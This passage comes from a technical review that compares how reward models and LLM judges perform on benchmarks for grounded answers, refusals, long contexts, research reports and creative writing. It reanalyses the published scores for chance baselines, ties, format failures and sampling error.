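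When they widened the gap between the two answers, the same reward models became more accurate on the same kinds of task. Benchmark designers can therefore raise or lower scores just by choosing which pairs to keep, so a fall from 94% on one benchmark to 76% on another is hard to interpret.

It is more informative to compare parts of a single benchmark that used the same rule for choosing pairs. RAG-RewardBench has six parts:

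- general helpfulness
- multi-hop reasoning, where the answer combines several documents
- citation, where errors include missing, excessive or wrong citations for individual sentences
- general harmlessness, including privacy
- abstention, where the documents don't contain enough to answer the question
- conflict, where some of the documents contain false information

The table shows seven of the 45 models. Random guessing would score 50% for every model, because Jin and colleagues gave generative models the two answers in both orders and averaged the results.

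| Reward model | Helpful | Multi-hop | Citation | Harmless | Abstention | Conflict | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 85.9 | 77.1 | 68.1 | 91.6 | 74.2 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 80.9 | 74.5 | 67.9 | 75.5 | 82.9 | 67.9 | 74.5 |
| Self-taught-Evaluator 70B | 69.8 | 69.0 | 76.5 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 82.1 | 72.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.2 | 67.6 | 71.1 | 46.8 | 74.4 | 79.9 | 70.0 |
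| GPT-4o | 75.2 | 68.1 | 64.4 | 64.2 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 69.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 77.1 | 68.0 | 57.3 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 73.3 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Tülu-3-8B-RM | 78.6 | 66.0 | 69.2 | 30.3 | 65.9 | 65.8 | 65.3 |

The best overall score was 78.3%. Across all the models, accuracy on citations averaged about ten points below accuracy on general helpfulness, and the smaller Skywork classifier scored 77% on general helpfulness but 57% on citations. The labels may explain some of this gap. When Jin and colleagues had a person check 50 pairs from each part, that person's judgements had a correlation with the benchmark's labels of 0.88 for general helpfulness but 0.78 for citations. However, Self-taught-Evaluator, a generative model that writes its own criteria before it judges, did better on citations (76.5%) than on general helpfulness (69.8%). So the citation labels are consistent enough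 for a reward model to match them fairly often, and the classifiers' lower scores probably reflect a real weakness.

The Tülu classifier's harmlessness score of 30% has a different explanation from the other low scores, because close pairs and random label errors only pull a score towards 50%. The person who checked the labels also agreed with them most closely on this part, with a correlation of 0.92. The classifier scores 79% on helpfulness but is systematically choosing the response that a safety judge would reject, much as Anthropic's early helpfulness models did.

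### Questions the documents don't answer

The same reasoning applies to refusals. If someone asks what the repairs to the Harwick ferry will cost, a faithful answer has to say that the notice in the earlier example gives no figure. ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs for judging grounded answers, covers this case and its opposite, in which the documents contain the answer and a refusal is wrong. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) used the benchmark to test four existing sequence classifiers.

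| Part of the benchmark | InternLM2 7B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork 8B | Skywork 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should answer | 78.8 | 84.4 | 92.8 | 88.8 |
| Should refuse | 12.4 | 31.2 | 8.0 | 23.2 |
| Faithfulness, questions | 71.2 | 75.2 | 72.8 | 76.8 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 67.6 | 67.2 | 62.8 | 61.2 |
| Completeness, questions | 46.8 | 53.2 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Completeness, summaries | 70.1 | 70.5 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
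| Conciseness, questions | 16.1 | 28.6 | 52.5 | 43.5 |
| Conciseness, summaries | 38.1 | 45.5 | 48.4 | 49.6 |
| Overall | 50.1 | 57.0 | 59.4 | 59.7 |

A reward model that always preferred an answer to a refusal, regardless of the documents, would score 100% in the first row and 0% in the second. The smaller Skywork classifier comes close, with 92.8% and 8.0%. Its average is 50.4%, so it shows almost no sign of using the documents to decide whether a question can be answered. This pattern is much stronger evidence of failed transfer than a general drop in accuracy, because neither close pairs nor random label errors could produce it.

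Preference training seems to have caused the problem. Coman and colleagues point out that Llama 3.1 8B, the base for the smaller Skywork classifier, scored 43.2% on the "should refuse" pairs when prompted as a judge. For generative models, the benchmark counts a verdict only if the model picks the right answer in both orders, so guessing scores 25%. Llama was above chance before preference training, and the classifier was far below chance afterwards. But Llama scored only 28.0% on the "should answer" pairs, so it hadn't learned when to refuse either. Training seems to have replaced a mild bias towards refusals with a strong bias towards answers.

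The two Skywork classifiers in this table also appear in the earlier tables. They score 93–94% on RewardBench, 73–76% on OpenGenAlign, 69–75% on RAG-RewardBench and 59–60% on ContextualJudgeBench. Most of the drop from RAG-RewardBench to ContextualJudgeBench comes from refusals and conciseness. On the four faithfulness and completeness rows alone, each classifier averages 68%.

RAG-RewardBench gives very different results on refusals. Its abstention pairs also concern questions that the documents can't answer, yet the smaller Skywork classifier scored 70.5% on them and the larger one 82.9%. The difference probably comes from how the pairs were chosen. ContextualJudgeBench pairs a refusal with an attempt to answer. For RAG-RewardBench, Jin and colleagues paired answers rated one to two points apart, so both answers in a pair may be refusals, one more helpful than the other. Pairs that set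 a clear refusal against a confident invention may have been excluded because their ratings were too far apart. Counting the refusals in the RAG-RewardBench pairs would show whether this explanation is right.

Stronger general models do better at refusing, but not reliably. OpenAI's o1 scored 96.0% on the "should answer" pairs and 48.4% on the "should refuse" pairs, against 25% for guessing. Its overall score of 55.3% looks lower than the classifiers' 59–60%, but the two aren't comparable. If c is the share of pairs a model gets right in both orders and d is the share on which its verdict changes with the order, its ordinary pairwise accuracy is

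c + d/2.

For o1, d could be anything from 0 to 44.7%, so its pairwise accuracy lies between 55.3% and 77.7%.

### Preferences for long and short answers

The conciseness rows, where the rejected answer contains more than the question called for, show a second systematic preference. InternLM2 7B chose the concise answer to a question only 16% of the time, so it was mostly rewarding length or detail. One would expect this from training data in which better answers also tend to be longer.

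In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) tested 14 chat models and several specialist reward models on 373 pairs from the same benchmark, leaving out those longer than 4,096 tokens. Most scored only slightly above chance, and most favoured the shorter answer, the opposite of the preference described above.

The scoring method explains much of the difference. A chat model has no reward score, so Franzone and colleagues used the probability it assigns to each answer, calculated by adding up the log probabilities of the tokens. Each log probability is zero or negative, so an extra token can never raise the total. In an invented example, a 20-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 scores 20 × ln 0.5 = −13.9. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 scores lower, at 100 × ln 0.8 = −22.3, even though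 each of its tokens is more likely. Dividing by the number of tokens reverses the result, with −0.69 for the short answer and −0.22 for the long one.

Jin and colleagues also used chat models' probabilities as scores, and the results were similarly weak, at 54% overall for Mixtral 8x7B and 60% for Tülu 3 70B. They then tried nine models fine-tuned to answer from retrieved documents. These scored on average less than one point higher than the models they were made from. At least by this measure, this fine-tuning barely changed which answers the models assigned higher probability.

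Franzone and colleagues did divide by length for their own benchmark, LegalRewardBench. The benchmark uses questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with ten retrieved passages that may or may not include the one with the answer. Before further training, Gemma 2 2B scored 61.8% and Ministral 8B 59.3%. With only 156 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so both are a little above chance at best.

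Ministral 8B scored 54.2% on yes/no questions about American housing law that came with the relevant statutes. It chose "Yes" almost every time, so it was right on 100% of the questions whose answer was yes and 0.3% of those whose answer was no. The overall score therefore mainly reflects the proportion of questions whose answer was yes.

### Documents of up to 128,000 tokens

These tests provide little evidence about long documents, but Long-RewardBench covers contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and seven tasks: questions about documents, summarisation, safety, learning from examples in the prompt, citation, code and maths. Tang and colleagues report that even strong reward models fall below 50% once the context exceeds 4,000 tokens, and describe the models' judgements as close to random.

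That claim comes from a preliminary test of four generative models on two tasks, answering questions about a single document and reasoning over synthetic text. The test used 150 pairs in each length range. The paper's fuller results cover all seven tasks and don't support the claim as a general rule. The table gives pairwise accuracy for eight of the 12 generative models, before any training by Tang and colleagues.

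| Context (tokens) | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selene-Mini 8B | Skywork-Critic 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Hermes 3 70B | Con-J 7B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 61.4 | 57.9 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 74.9 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 44.0 |
| 8K | 57.1 | 49.0 | 58.0 | 58.1 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 55.0 | 13.6 |
| 16K | 59.6 | 57.5 | 51.0 | 60.5 | 44.5 | 30.1 | 27.4 | 0 |
| 32K | 64.2 | 56.5 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 20.4 | 16.8 | 0 |
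| 64K | 69.8 | 64.7 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 45.7 | 15.5 | 19.0 | 0 |
| 128K | 80.8 | 80.9 | 57.0 | 42.6 | 36.5 | 9.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-72B never falls below 57% and scores highest on the longest inputs. Gemini falls below 50% once, by one point. Selene-Mini was one of the four models in the preliminary test, but here it stays above 50% at every length. Seven of the 12 models are still above 50% at 8,000 tokens, but only three are at 128,000. Many of these models do break down on long inputs, though at very different lengths, and some don't break down at all.

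A model that picked at random would get about half the pairs right, so poor judgement alone can't explain the lowest scores. To get every pair wrong, a model would have to identify the better answer each time and choose the other. Gemma 2's scores of zero almost certainly mean that it produced no usable verdicts. Its context window is only about 8,000 tokens, and its score reaches zero at the first length beyond that limit. An evaluator built on Llama 3, which has the same limit, also scores zero from 16,000 tokens.

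Tang and colleagues themselves attribute the below-chance scores to output format. When they read the models' outputs on long inputs, they often found verdicts in the wrong form, verdicts that ignored the document, and explanations that contradicted the verdict. If u is the share of pairs on which a model gives a usable verdict and v is its accuracy on those pairs, then

score = u × v.

Llama 3.3 70B scores 36.5% at 128,000 tokens. It could be giving a usable verdict 73% of the time and getting half of those right, which is no better than guessing. Or it could be giving one only 46% of the time and getting 80% of those right, which would mean it judges well but often formats its verdict badly. Reporting the rate of usable verdicts alongside the score would distinguish the two cases. Either is a problem for a developer who needs a verdict on every answer, but stricter control of the output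 might fix the second and not the first.

The rise at 128,000 tokens should also be treated with caution, because the mix of tasks changes with length. Across the whole benchmark, safety accounts for 24% of the items at 4,000 tokens and none from 32,000 upwards, while questions about a single document rise from 4% to 45% over the full range. Gemini scored only 37.9% on safety, so some of its apparent improvement on long inputs probably comes from the absence of safety items. The samples are also fairly small. Nearly all the percentages at 128,000 tokens are consistent with a sample of 115 pairs, which would give a margin of error of about nine points at 50%. Skywork-Critic's 42.6% would then be within the range expected from guessing.

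Tang and colleagues also report an overall average that combines the pairs with rankings of two to four answers, and give 37.5% as the score for guessing. Only three of the 12 generative models beat that: Qwen2.5-72B (42.7%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (40.9%) and Llama 3.3 70B (37.8%). The 37.5% figure may be too low. The average gives roughly equal weight to pairs and rankings, so if the rankings earn credit for each answer in the right position, as the paper's formula implies, guessing would average about 43%, and no generative model would beat it.

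Sequence classifiers can't fail on format, because they output a number for any input. Tang and colleagues tested two of them, each with 8 billion parameters, and said that strong classifiers are already accurate enough to leave little room for improvement. GRM-Llama3-8B averaged 47.6% and Skywork-Reward-V2 50.1%, more than any of the generative models. On pairs alone, Skywork-Reward-V2 scored between 59% and 83% on every task, including 80.5% on summaries. These scores suggest that reward models trained mainly on short text can judge at least some long inputs.

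The classifiers' results are uneven, though. GRM scored 79.4% on OpenGenAlign's summaries of BBC articles but only 47.5% on Long-RewardBench's summaries. Long-RewardBench's sources are much longer, and GRM is built on Llama 3, which has a limit of about 8,000 tokens. But length may not be the only cause, because the labels also differ. OpenGenAlign uses o3's verdict, while Long-RewardBench uses word overlap with a reference. Skywork-Reward-V2 also ranked two answers correctly in only 41.0% of 300 cases. Bad formatting can't explain that score, but the overlap metric might, if it marks down correct answers for extra detail that the classifier rewards.

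### Several sources at once

Most of the models above date from 2024 or 2025. In October 2026, Zhao, Hao and colleagues tested newer ones on a harder kind of grounding in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*. An answer can be correct and fully cited but still rest on weak evidence, for example when three websites all repeat one press release. The researchers examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had passed a check of the final answer, and in 85 of them (33%) the cited sources weren't independent.

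Their benchmark, CSEG-Bench, has 1,160 search answers with the retrieved documents. A judge works through up to six questions in order:

1. Does the main claim cite a relevant document?
2. Do at least two cited documents support it?
3. Do those documents go back to independent sources?
4. If the sources disagree, does the answer acknowledge it?
5. Does the answer state a consensus without exaggeration, or say which source takes which side?
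6. In a conflict, does it weigh the sources' authority and date?

Each answer is labelled with the number of the first question it fails, or 7 if it passes them all. Guessing at random among the seven labels would be right 14% of the time, and always giving the most common label would be right a little over 20% of the time. Zhao and colleagues ran open-weight language models as judges, most of them with different amounts of reasoning before each verdict. The table shows the percentage of labels they got exactly right.

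| Model | Least reasoning tested | Most reasoning tested |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | not tested | 86.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.6 | 76.0 |
| Hy3 | 63.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.9 | 52.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.6 | 50.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 49.4 | 41.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 30.1 | 21.9 |

Errors accumulate under this procedure. A judge that answers each question correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all six questions right in only 74% of the longest cases (0.95⁶). DeepSeek's 76% may therefore reflect quite accurate individual judgements. GLM's 86.6% shows that an open model can do this task well without special training.

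More reasoning helped some models and hurt others. At its highest reasoning setting, Gemma 4 used about six times as many tokens but did worse than with no reasoning, and no better than a judge that always gave the most common label. Its labels were off by an average of three steps on the seven-point scale. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when a model doesn't understand the criteria well, longer reasoning can lead it to misjudge the boundaries between them.

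## Tests of existing reward models on essays, long answers and research reports

The two main benchmarks of long answers give different results about which kind of reward model is better. A small sequence classifier does as well as the best LLM judges on Long-form RewardBench, but on DeepResearch RewardBench the large LLM judges beat every classifier, most by a wide margin. Developers need to know which result applies to their task, because a small classifier costs much less to run and directly outputs the number used as the reward in reinforcement learning.

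### A tie on long answers

Huang and colleagues tested more than 20 reward models on general questions, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and maths. The table gives accuracy (%) for eight of them. The last column averages the four tasks other than maths, weighted by their number of items.

| Model | Type | Questions | Documents | Chat | Writing | Maths | Total | Without maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
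| Skywork-Reward-V2 3B | classifier | 87.5 | 57.3 | 72.8 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 74.9 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 58.0 | 70.6 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 74.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 57.1 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 74.4 | 72.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | classifier | 59.7 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 81.6 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B-SFT-RM-RB2 | classifier | 59.7 | 74.0 | 81.2 | 83.1 | 69.2 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
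| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLM judge | 58.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 72.2 | 90.2 | 73.6 | 66.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | classifier | 85.9 | 57.7 | 74.9 | 74.5 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 46.5 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 56.9 | 73.1 | 60.9 | 56.0 |

The top four models score within half a point of one another. With about 1,600 items, each total has a margin of error of about two points, so the four are effectively tied.

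LLM judges did best on maths, where Gemini scored 90.2% and only one classifier in the published ranking scored above 73%. Huang and colleagues think this is because a judge can work through a solution before judging it, whereas a classifier must score it in one pass. But a maths solution, unlike an essay, has a checkable answer. On the other four tasks, the two 70B classifiers scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1, though sampling error could explain the difference.

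The two Skywork-V2 classifiers score 86–88% on general questions, where no other model exceeds 61%, but only 57–58% on answers based on documents, where most of the others reach 70% or more. Somebody may have swapped the two columns. Reversing the swap would make their question scores normal, but it would put their document scores eight to ten points above the next best model's. Their totals are also 0.6 and 1.4 points lower than their task scores imply, while nearly all the other totals match. The smaller model's first place depends on its question score. If the true score were 60%, like the other strong classifiers', its total would be about 71.5% and it would drop to around eighth.

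Smaller language models fine-tuned as judges did badly, mostly because they didn't follow the required output format. Skywork-Critic 8B scored 25.1% at picking the best of four answers, and 68.8% of its outputs were invalid. If invalid outputs count as errors, about 80% of its usable verdicts were right (0.251 / 0.312). Selene-Mini 8B usually followed the format, with 7.9% of outputs invalid, but only 62% of its usable verdicts were right. Huang and colleagues say these models have overfitted to choosing between two answers.

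### A clear lead for large judges on research reports

Liu and colleagues tested 19 models on groups of two, three or four research reports. The average in this table also includes accuracy at putting three or four reports in the right order. Guessing would give an average of about 36%.

| Model | Type | Best of 2 | Best of 3 | Best of 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLM judge | 81.9 | 91.3 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
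| Qwen3-235B Instruct | LLM judge | 81.3 | 84.8 | 78.8 | 77.8 |
| Kimi K2 | LLM judge | 87.5 | 79.7 | 66.7 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 91.9 | 60.1 | 57.6 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | LLM judge | 80.0 | 62.3 | 54.5 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | classifier | 66.3 | 69.6 | 72.7 | 63.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | classifier | 68.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 61.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 3B | classifier | 64.4 | 65.2 | 66.7 | 59.8 |
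| Prometheus 7B | generative reward model | 50.3 | 31.2 | 18.2 | 36.4 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that generative models are better than classifiers at this task and that each type may have its own ceiling. However, their comparison does not separate the effect of model type from that of size. Seven large general models beat all nine classifiers, but eight of those classifiers have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the best one has 70 billion. Prometheus, the only small generative model, does no better than guessing.

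GPT-4.1's results are hard to explain. A judge that is right on 92% of pairs should pick the best of three about 84% of the time (0.92²) if its errors are independent, but GPT-4.1 did so only 60% of the time. One possible reason is that it had an unfair advantage on the pairs, because Liu and colleagues had used it at an early stage to score some of the reports. Another is that it is less accurate when a prompt contains several long reports. The three classifiers in the table, which read one report at a time, did about as well on the larger groups as on the pairs, though several weaker classifiers did much worse. The 70B model improved from 66% to 73%, so the larger groups may contain clearer winners than the pairs. These results give some support to the second explanation, although there are only 33 groups of four.

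### Judging by the wrong criteria

To find out why the judges failed, Liu and colleagues read 52 cases in which at least two of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had picked the wrong report. In 33 cases (63.5%), the judge had rewarded qualities that weren't in the rubric. Four cases (7.7%) came from gaps in the judge's knowledge, four from ignoring missing or invented references, and four from mistaking length and layout for depth. In the other seven, Gemini gave no explanation.

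Some of the rarer errors concern hallucination. Two reports on Chinese cinema gave the box office takings of the film *Nezha 2* as 154.46 yi yuan, where one yi is 100 million. Qwen3 misread yi as "billion" and labelled the figure fabricated in the better report but not in the other. In another case, Gemini rewarded an unreferenced report for details such as a "60.82% power reduction", despite noting that the report's sources might not be real.

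The largest category, with 33 cases, is harder to interpret because the judges never saw the rubric. In the earlier example about reinforcement learning and distillation, all three judges preferred the rejected report for its newer references and concrete results. Many readers would agree with them, and the judges couldn't tell from the question which points the rubric weighted most. The category therefore mixes poor judgement with reasonable disagreement about what matters in a report.

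Showing the judge the criteria reduces errors of this kind on some texts but not on others. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested seven language models, one of them both with and without reasoning, on texts that experts had scored or ranked. Adding a rubric raised average accuracy from 55% to 71% on 200 Chinese research reports from DeepResearch Bench, one of the two sources for Liu and colleagues' benchmark, but only from 42% to 48% on 640 newer reports. Rubrics made the judges worse at assessing the content of scientific surveys (58% to 49%) and the insight of medical reviews (52% to 48%). So a lack of criteria explains many of the errors on some research reports, but a rubric doesn't help a judge that can't tell whether a text meets it.

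### Comparing answers side by side and scoring them singly

An LLM judge can read all the answers together and pick the best, or it can mark each one separately. Both studies found that judging the answers together worked much better. Liu and colleagues measured an average advantage of 24.8 points on pairs, 26.0 on groups of three and 28.4 on groups of four. When Qwen3-235B Instruct marked reports separately, it was right on only 52.5% of pairs. Huang and colleagues found gaps of 20 to 40 points for five of the six judges they tested both ways. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 74.6% when it read the answers together and 53.1% when it marked them separately.

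The main reason is ties. Liu and colleagues noticed that judges gave most reports the same few marks, usually 80 or 85. If t is the share of pairs that tie and p is the judge's accuracy on the rest, breaking ties at random gives an accuracy of

(1 − t)p + t/2.

But both benchmarks count a tie as an error, so the accuracy is only

(1 − t)p.

A judge that ties on 30% of pairs and gets 75% of the others right would score 52.5% under this rule, which gives no credit for ties. That is the same as Qwen3's result. With ties broken at random, the judge would score 67.5%. The published gaps therefore make single scoring look worse than it would be in a system that picks one of the top-scoring answers.

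*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured such ties directly, on shorter chat answers. GPT-5 marked the answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different marks. On 7,000 pairs, it tied 59.8% of the time when it marked the answers separately and 3.9% of the time when it compared them. Comparison also raised accuracy from 60.5% to 80.6%, with each tie counted as half right. Where the separate marks had tied but the reference labels showed a preference, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could evidently tell those answers apart, but its marks were too coarse to show the difference.

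Seeing the answers together also removes the need for an absolute standard. To mark one report out of 100, a judge has to decide what a typical report on that subject would deserve, but to compare reports it only has to find the differences between them. However, comparing 16 answers in pairs takes 120 comparisons, while marking them individually takes only 16 marks. Putting many long reports into one prompt can overwhelm the judge, as may have happened to GPT-4.1. Landesberg also found that comparison didn't always help in stricter tests with four answers.

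Claude Opus 4 may be an exception, but its reported results are inconsistent. Huang and colleagues list its total for single scoring as 58.9%, compared with 74.4% when it chose among the answers. But the single-scoring results they list for the five tasks imply a total of about 73%. If the task scores are right, Claude did almost as well with single scoring as it did when choosing among the answers.

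The lead of LLM judges over classifiers on research reports depends on whether the judge sees both reports at once. Qwen3 reached 81.3% when it compared reports in pairs, but only 52.5% when it scored each one separately. The 70B classifier reached 66.3%, and classifiers always score one answer at a time and rarely give two the same score. An LLM judge can therefore help someone choose between finished reports, but it is less useful for a training loop that needs a separate score for every report than its pairwise results suggest.

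### Writing that people have judged

The labels in both benchmarks started out as AI scores. Two datasets of creative writing use human judgements instead, and how well a model does on them depends heavily on whether it was trained on similar judgements.

Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, built WritingPreferenceBench from 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts. Trained annotators marked each text from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional effect. The researchers removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear departures from the prompt, then kept pairs in which at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the marks differed by at least one point. Four classifiers averaged 52.7% accuracy, barely above guessing, and 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9%.

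The three generative reward models, which reason before they decide, averaged 64.6% over both languages, about 12 points above the classifiers' 52.7%. Ying and colleagues report a gap of 29 points because they compare the classifiers with a single generative model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 81.8% in English. That model also accounts for most of the 12-point gap, since the other two averaged only 58%. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation for the gap, because OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English at a high reasoning setting. At least one row of the paper's results table is almost certainly wrong, as two unrelated classifiers, AceMath 7B and Skywork Gemma 27B, have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres and the same average.

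The claim that models are very unstable across genres rests partly on very small samples. The lowest and highest classifier scores, 18.2% and 81.8%, are both for Chinese poetry and correspond to 2 and 9 correct out of 11 pairs. A model that guessed would get a score at least that far from 50% about 7% of the time, so if all 21 models guessed, one or two would be expected to do so.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) is more encouraging for both types. It uses stories from a Reddit forum where people write in response to a prompt and readers vote. In each of the 2,480 test pairs, the winning story has at least 25% more votes than the other, even though it was posted later and had less time to collect them. Winning stories tended to be longer, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. The stories average 550 words.

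Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best untrained judge, at 73%. After training on about 44,000 earlier pairs from the same forum, the best classifier and the best generative reward model both reached 78%. This is the fairest comparison of the two types here, because the models had similar sizes and the same training data, and it shows no real difference between them. The classifier was based on Llama 8B, and an untrained Llama 3.1 8B judge scored only 58%, so training on preferences from the same forum added about 20 points.

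The generative model's accuracy fell to 72% when it was asked to write out its reasoning before its verdict. It had learned this reasoning from explanations that GPT-4.1 wrote for the training pairs, and those explanations may not match readers' actual reasons for voting. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, which is that a model choosing between only two verdicts can often pick the right one for bad reasons, and training that checks only the verdict reinforces those reasons too.

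Reddit votes are an imperfect measure of quality, so Fein and colleagues also tested whether new readers agreed with their classifier. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the classifier chose the best and worst. Readers preferred its best story 57% of the time and its worst 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance, but the classifier's result is still modest for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories.

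### Why the benchmarks disagree

The choice of models can't explain the disagreement, because five models, three classifiers and two judges, were tested on both benchmarks (Gemini perhaps in a slightly different version). On Long-form RewardBench, the classifiers average 73.6% and the judges 74.1%. On DeepResearch RewardBench, the classifiers average 61.7% and the judges 75.1%. The judges' lead is half a point on the first benchmark and about 13 points on the second, although the scales differ.

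Length probably accounts for some of this. In Long-form RewardBench, the chosen answers are on average 33–55% longer than the rejected ones on every task except maths, where they are only 5% longer. Liu and colleagues matched their reports for length, so a classifier that has learned to favour long answers would have an advantage only on Long-form RewardBench. The classifiers fall behind on maths even in that benchmark, which fits this explanation, but could also be because step-by-step checking helps on maths. A baseline that always picks the longest of the four answers would show how much of the classifiers' success length could account for.

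The gap in quality between the answers may matter as much. On Long-form RewardBench, many chosen answers come from large commercial models, while the rejected ones come mostly from smaller models, so a classifier may only need to recognise a stronger writer's style. The effect is clearest on writing, where Skywork's older Llama 8B classifier picks the best of four texts 73.8% of the time. On Ying and colleagues' pairs, in which both texts come from leading models, a Skywork classifier of the same size gets 52–53%. At 53% accuracy on pairs, it would pick the best of four texts less than a third of the time. So on Long-form RewardBench the classifier detects something other than what trained readers value when both texts are competent.

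The labels could also favour LLM judges over classifiers. Chen and colleagues criticise Long-form RewardBench because LLM judges made most of its labels, which may make the test circular. But GPT-4o, which originally scored the answers, came last in the published ranking. An advantage is more plausible on DeepResearch RewardBench, because Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2 are related to models used in the labelling and GPT-4.1 did some early scoring. Shared preferences might explain why Gemini comes first there, but they can't explain why Qwen3-235B, which has no such connection, averages 77.8%, 14 points above the best classifier.

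That leaves subject matter, size and training. A report on sovereign wealth funds or neural network architectures is hard to judge without knowledge of the field, and a model with hundreds of billions of parameters holds more of that knowledge than one with 8 billion. Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, provide some evidence on size and training from a different kind of writing task. They took requests with five requirements for content, style, format or length, removed up to four requirements from each, and had DeepSeek-R1 answer every version. The more requirements they removed, the lower the answer should rank. The shares below of pairs in the right order are calculated from the rank correlations they report, assuming no ties.

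| Reward model | Pairs in the right order | Whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B | 88% | 32.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 8B | 91% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B as a judge | 93% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B as a judge | 97% | 78.7% |
| Ren and colleagues' 7B classifier | 97% | 78.0% |
| Human annotators | 98% | 79.4% |

The 7B judge beat classifiers of about the same size that had been trained on general preferences, so judges don't do better only because they are larger. But Ren and colleagues' classifier, trained on pairs made by removing requirements, matched a judge ten times its size. Along with the LitBench results, this suggests that classifiers lag on long texts mainly because they were trained on the wrong preferences. Research reports are much longer and harder to judge than the texts in either test, so finding out whether this is also true of reports would require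 training a classifier on them.

### Whether general scores predict long-form scores

Liu and colleagues report a strong correlation between scores on DeepResearch RewardBench and scores on both versions of RewardBench, and recommend general scores as a proxy for long-form ones. This would let developers run only the cheaper general benchmark. However, Zhang and colleagues say that a high RewardBench score doesn't guarantee a good result on OpenGenAlign, whose answers are grounded but fairly short.

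Zhang and colleagues' eight models do seem to support them, with a correlation of −0.19 between RewardBench and OpenGenAlign scores. But this depends on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, which has the lowest RewardBench score (88.8) and the highest OpenGenAlign score (78.1). Without it, the correlation is +0.60. There is no good reason to exclude that model, but the change shows that eight models are too few to tell whether the correlation is positive or negative. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.79 to 0.59 with all eight models and from −0.28 to 0.93 with seven.

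A second problem is restricted range. Zhang and colleagues chose models with high RewardBench scores, so all eight fall between 88.8 and 94.4. Among models that are so close together, small accidents of training or sampling can easily change the order. If the correlation across all models is r, and the spread (standard deviation) of general scores in the sample is a fraction u of the full spread, the expected correlation in the sample is

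ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

This assumes a straight-line relation with the same scatter throughout. If the true correlation were 0.8 and the sample had a quarter of the full spread, the correlation in the sample would be only 0.32. Similarly, height helps a great deal with scoring at basketball in the general population, but it predicts scoring much less among professionals, who are nearly all tall.

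Liu and colleagues' sample, by contrast, ranges from models that do worse than guessing to models that are right on more than 80% of pairs. Weak models do badly on every benchmark, which is enough to produce a strong correlation. A general score can therefore help a developer rule out a bad reward model without helping them choose between two good ones.

Huang and colleagues list models' scores on general benchmarks beside their Long-form RewardBench scores. Across 22 models, the long-form scores have a correlation of 0.62 with RewardBench 2, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. For the 16 models that also have a score on the original RewardBench, the correlation with that benchmark is 0.13. RewardBench 2 is harder than the original and, like most of Huang and colleagues' tasks, involves picking the best of four answers, so its higher correlation may come partly from the shared format.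 Even with a correlation of 0.62, the two benchmarks can rank a pair of models in opposite orders. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B scores 73.9 on RewardBench 2 and 65.4 on long answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 64.7 and 69.0.

A developer can reasonably use RewardBench 2 to rule out weak reward models. Collecting a few hundred pairs from the actual task would be a better way to choose among the rest.

### Newer judges

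Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind today's leading ones, but the newer results don't show that later models have solved the problem.

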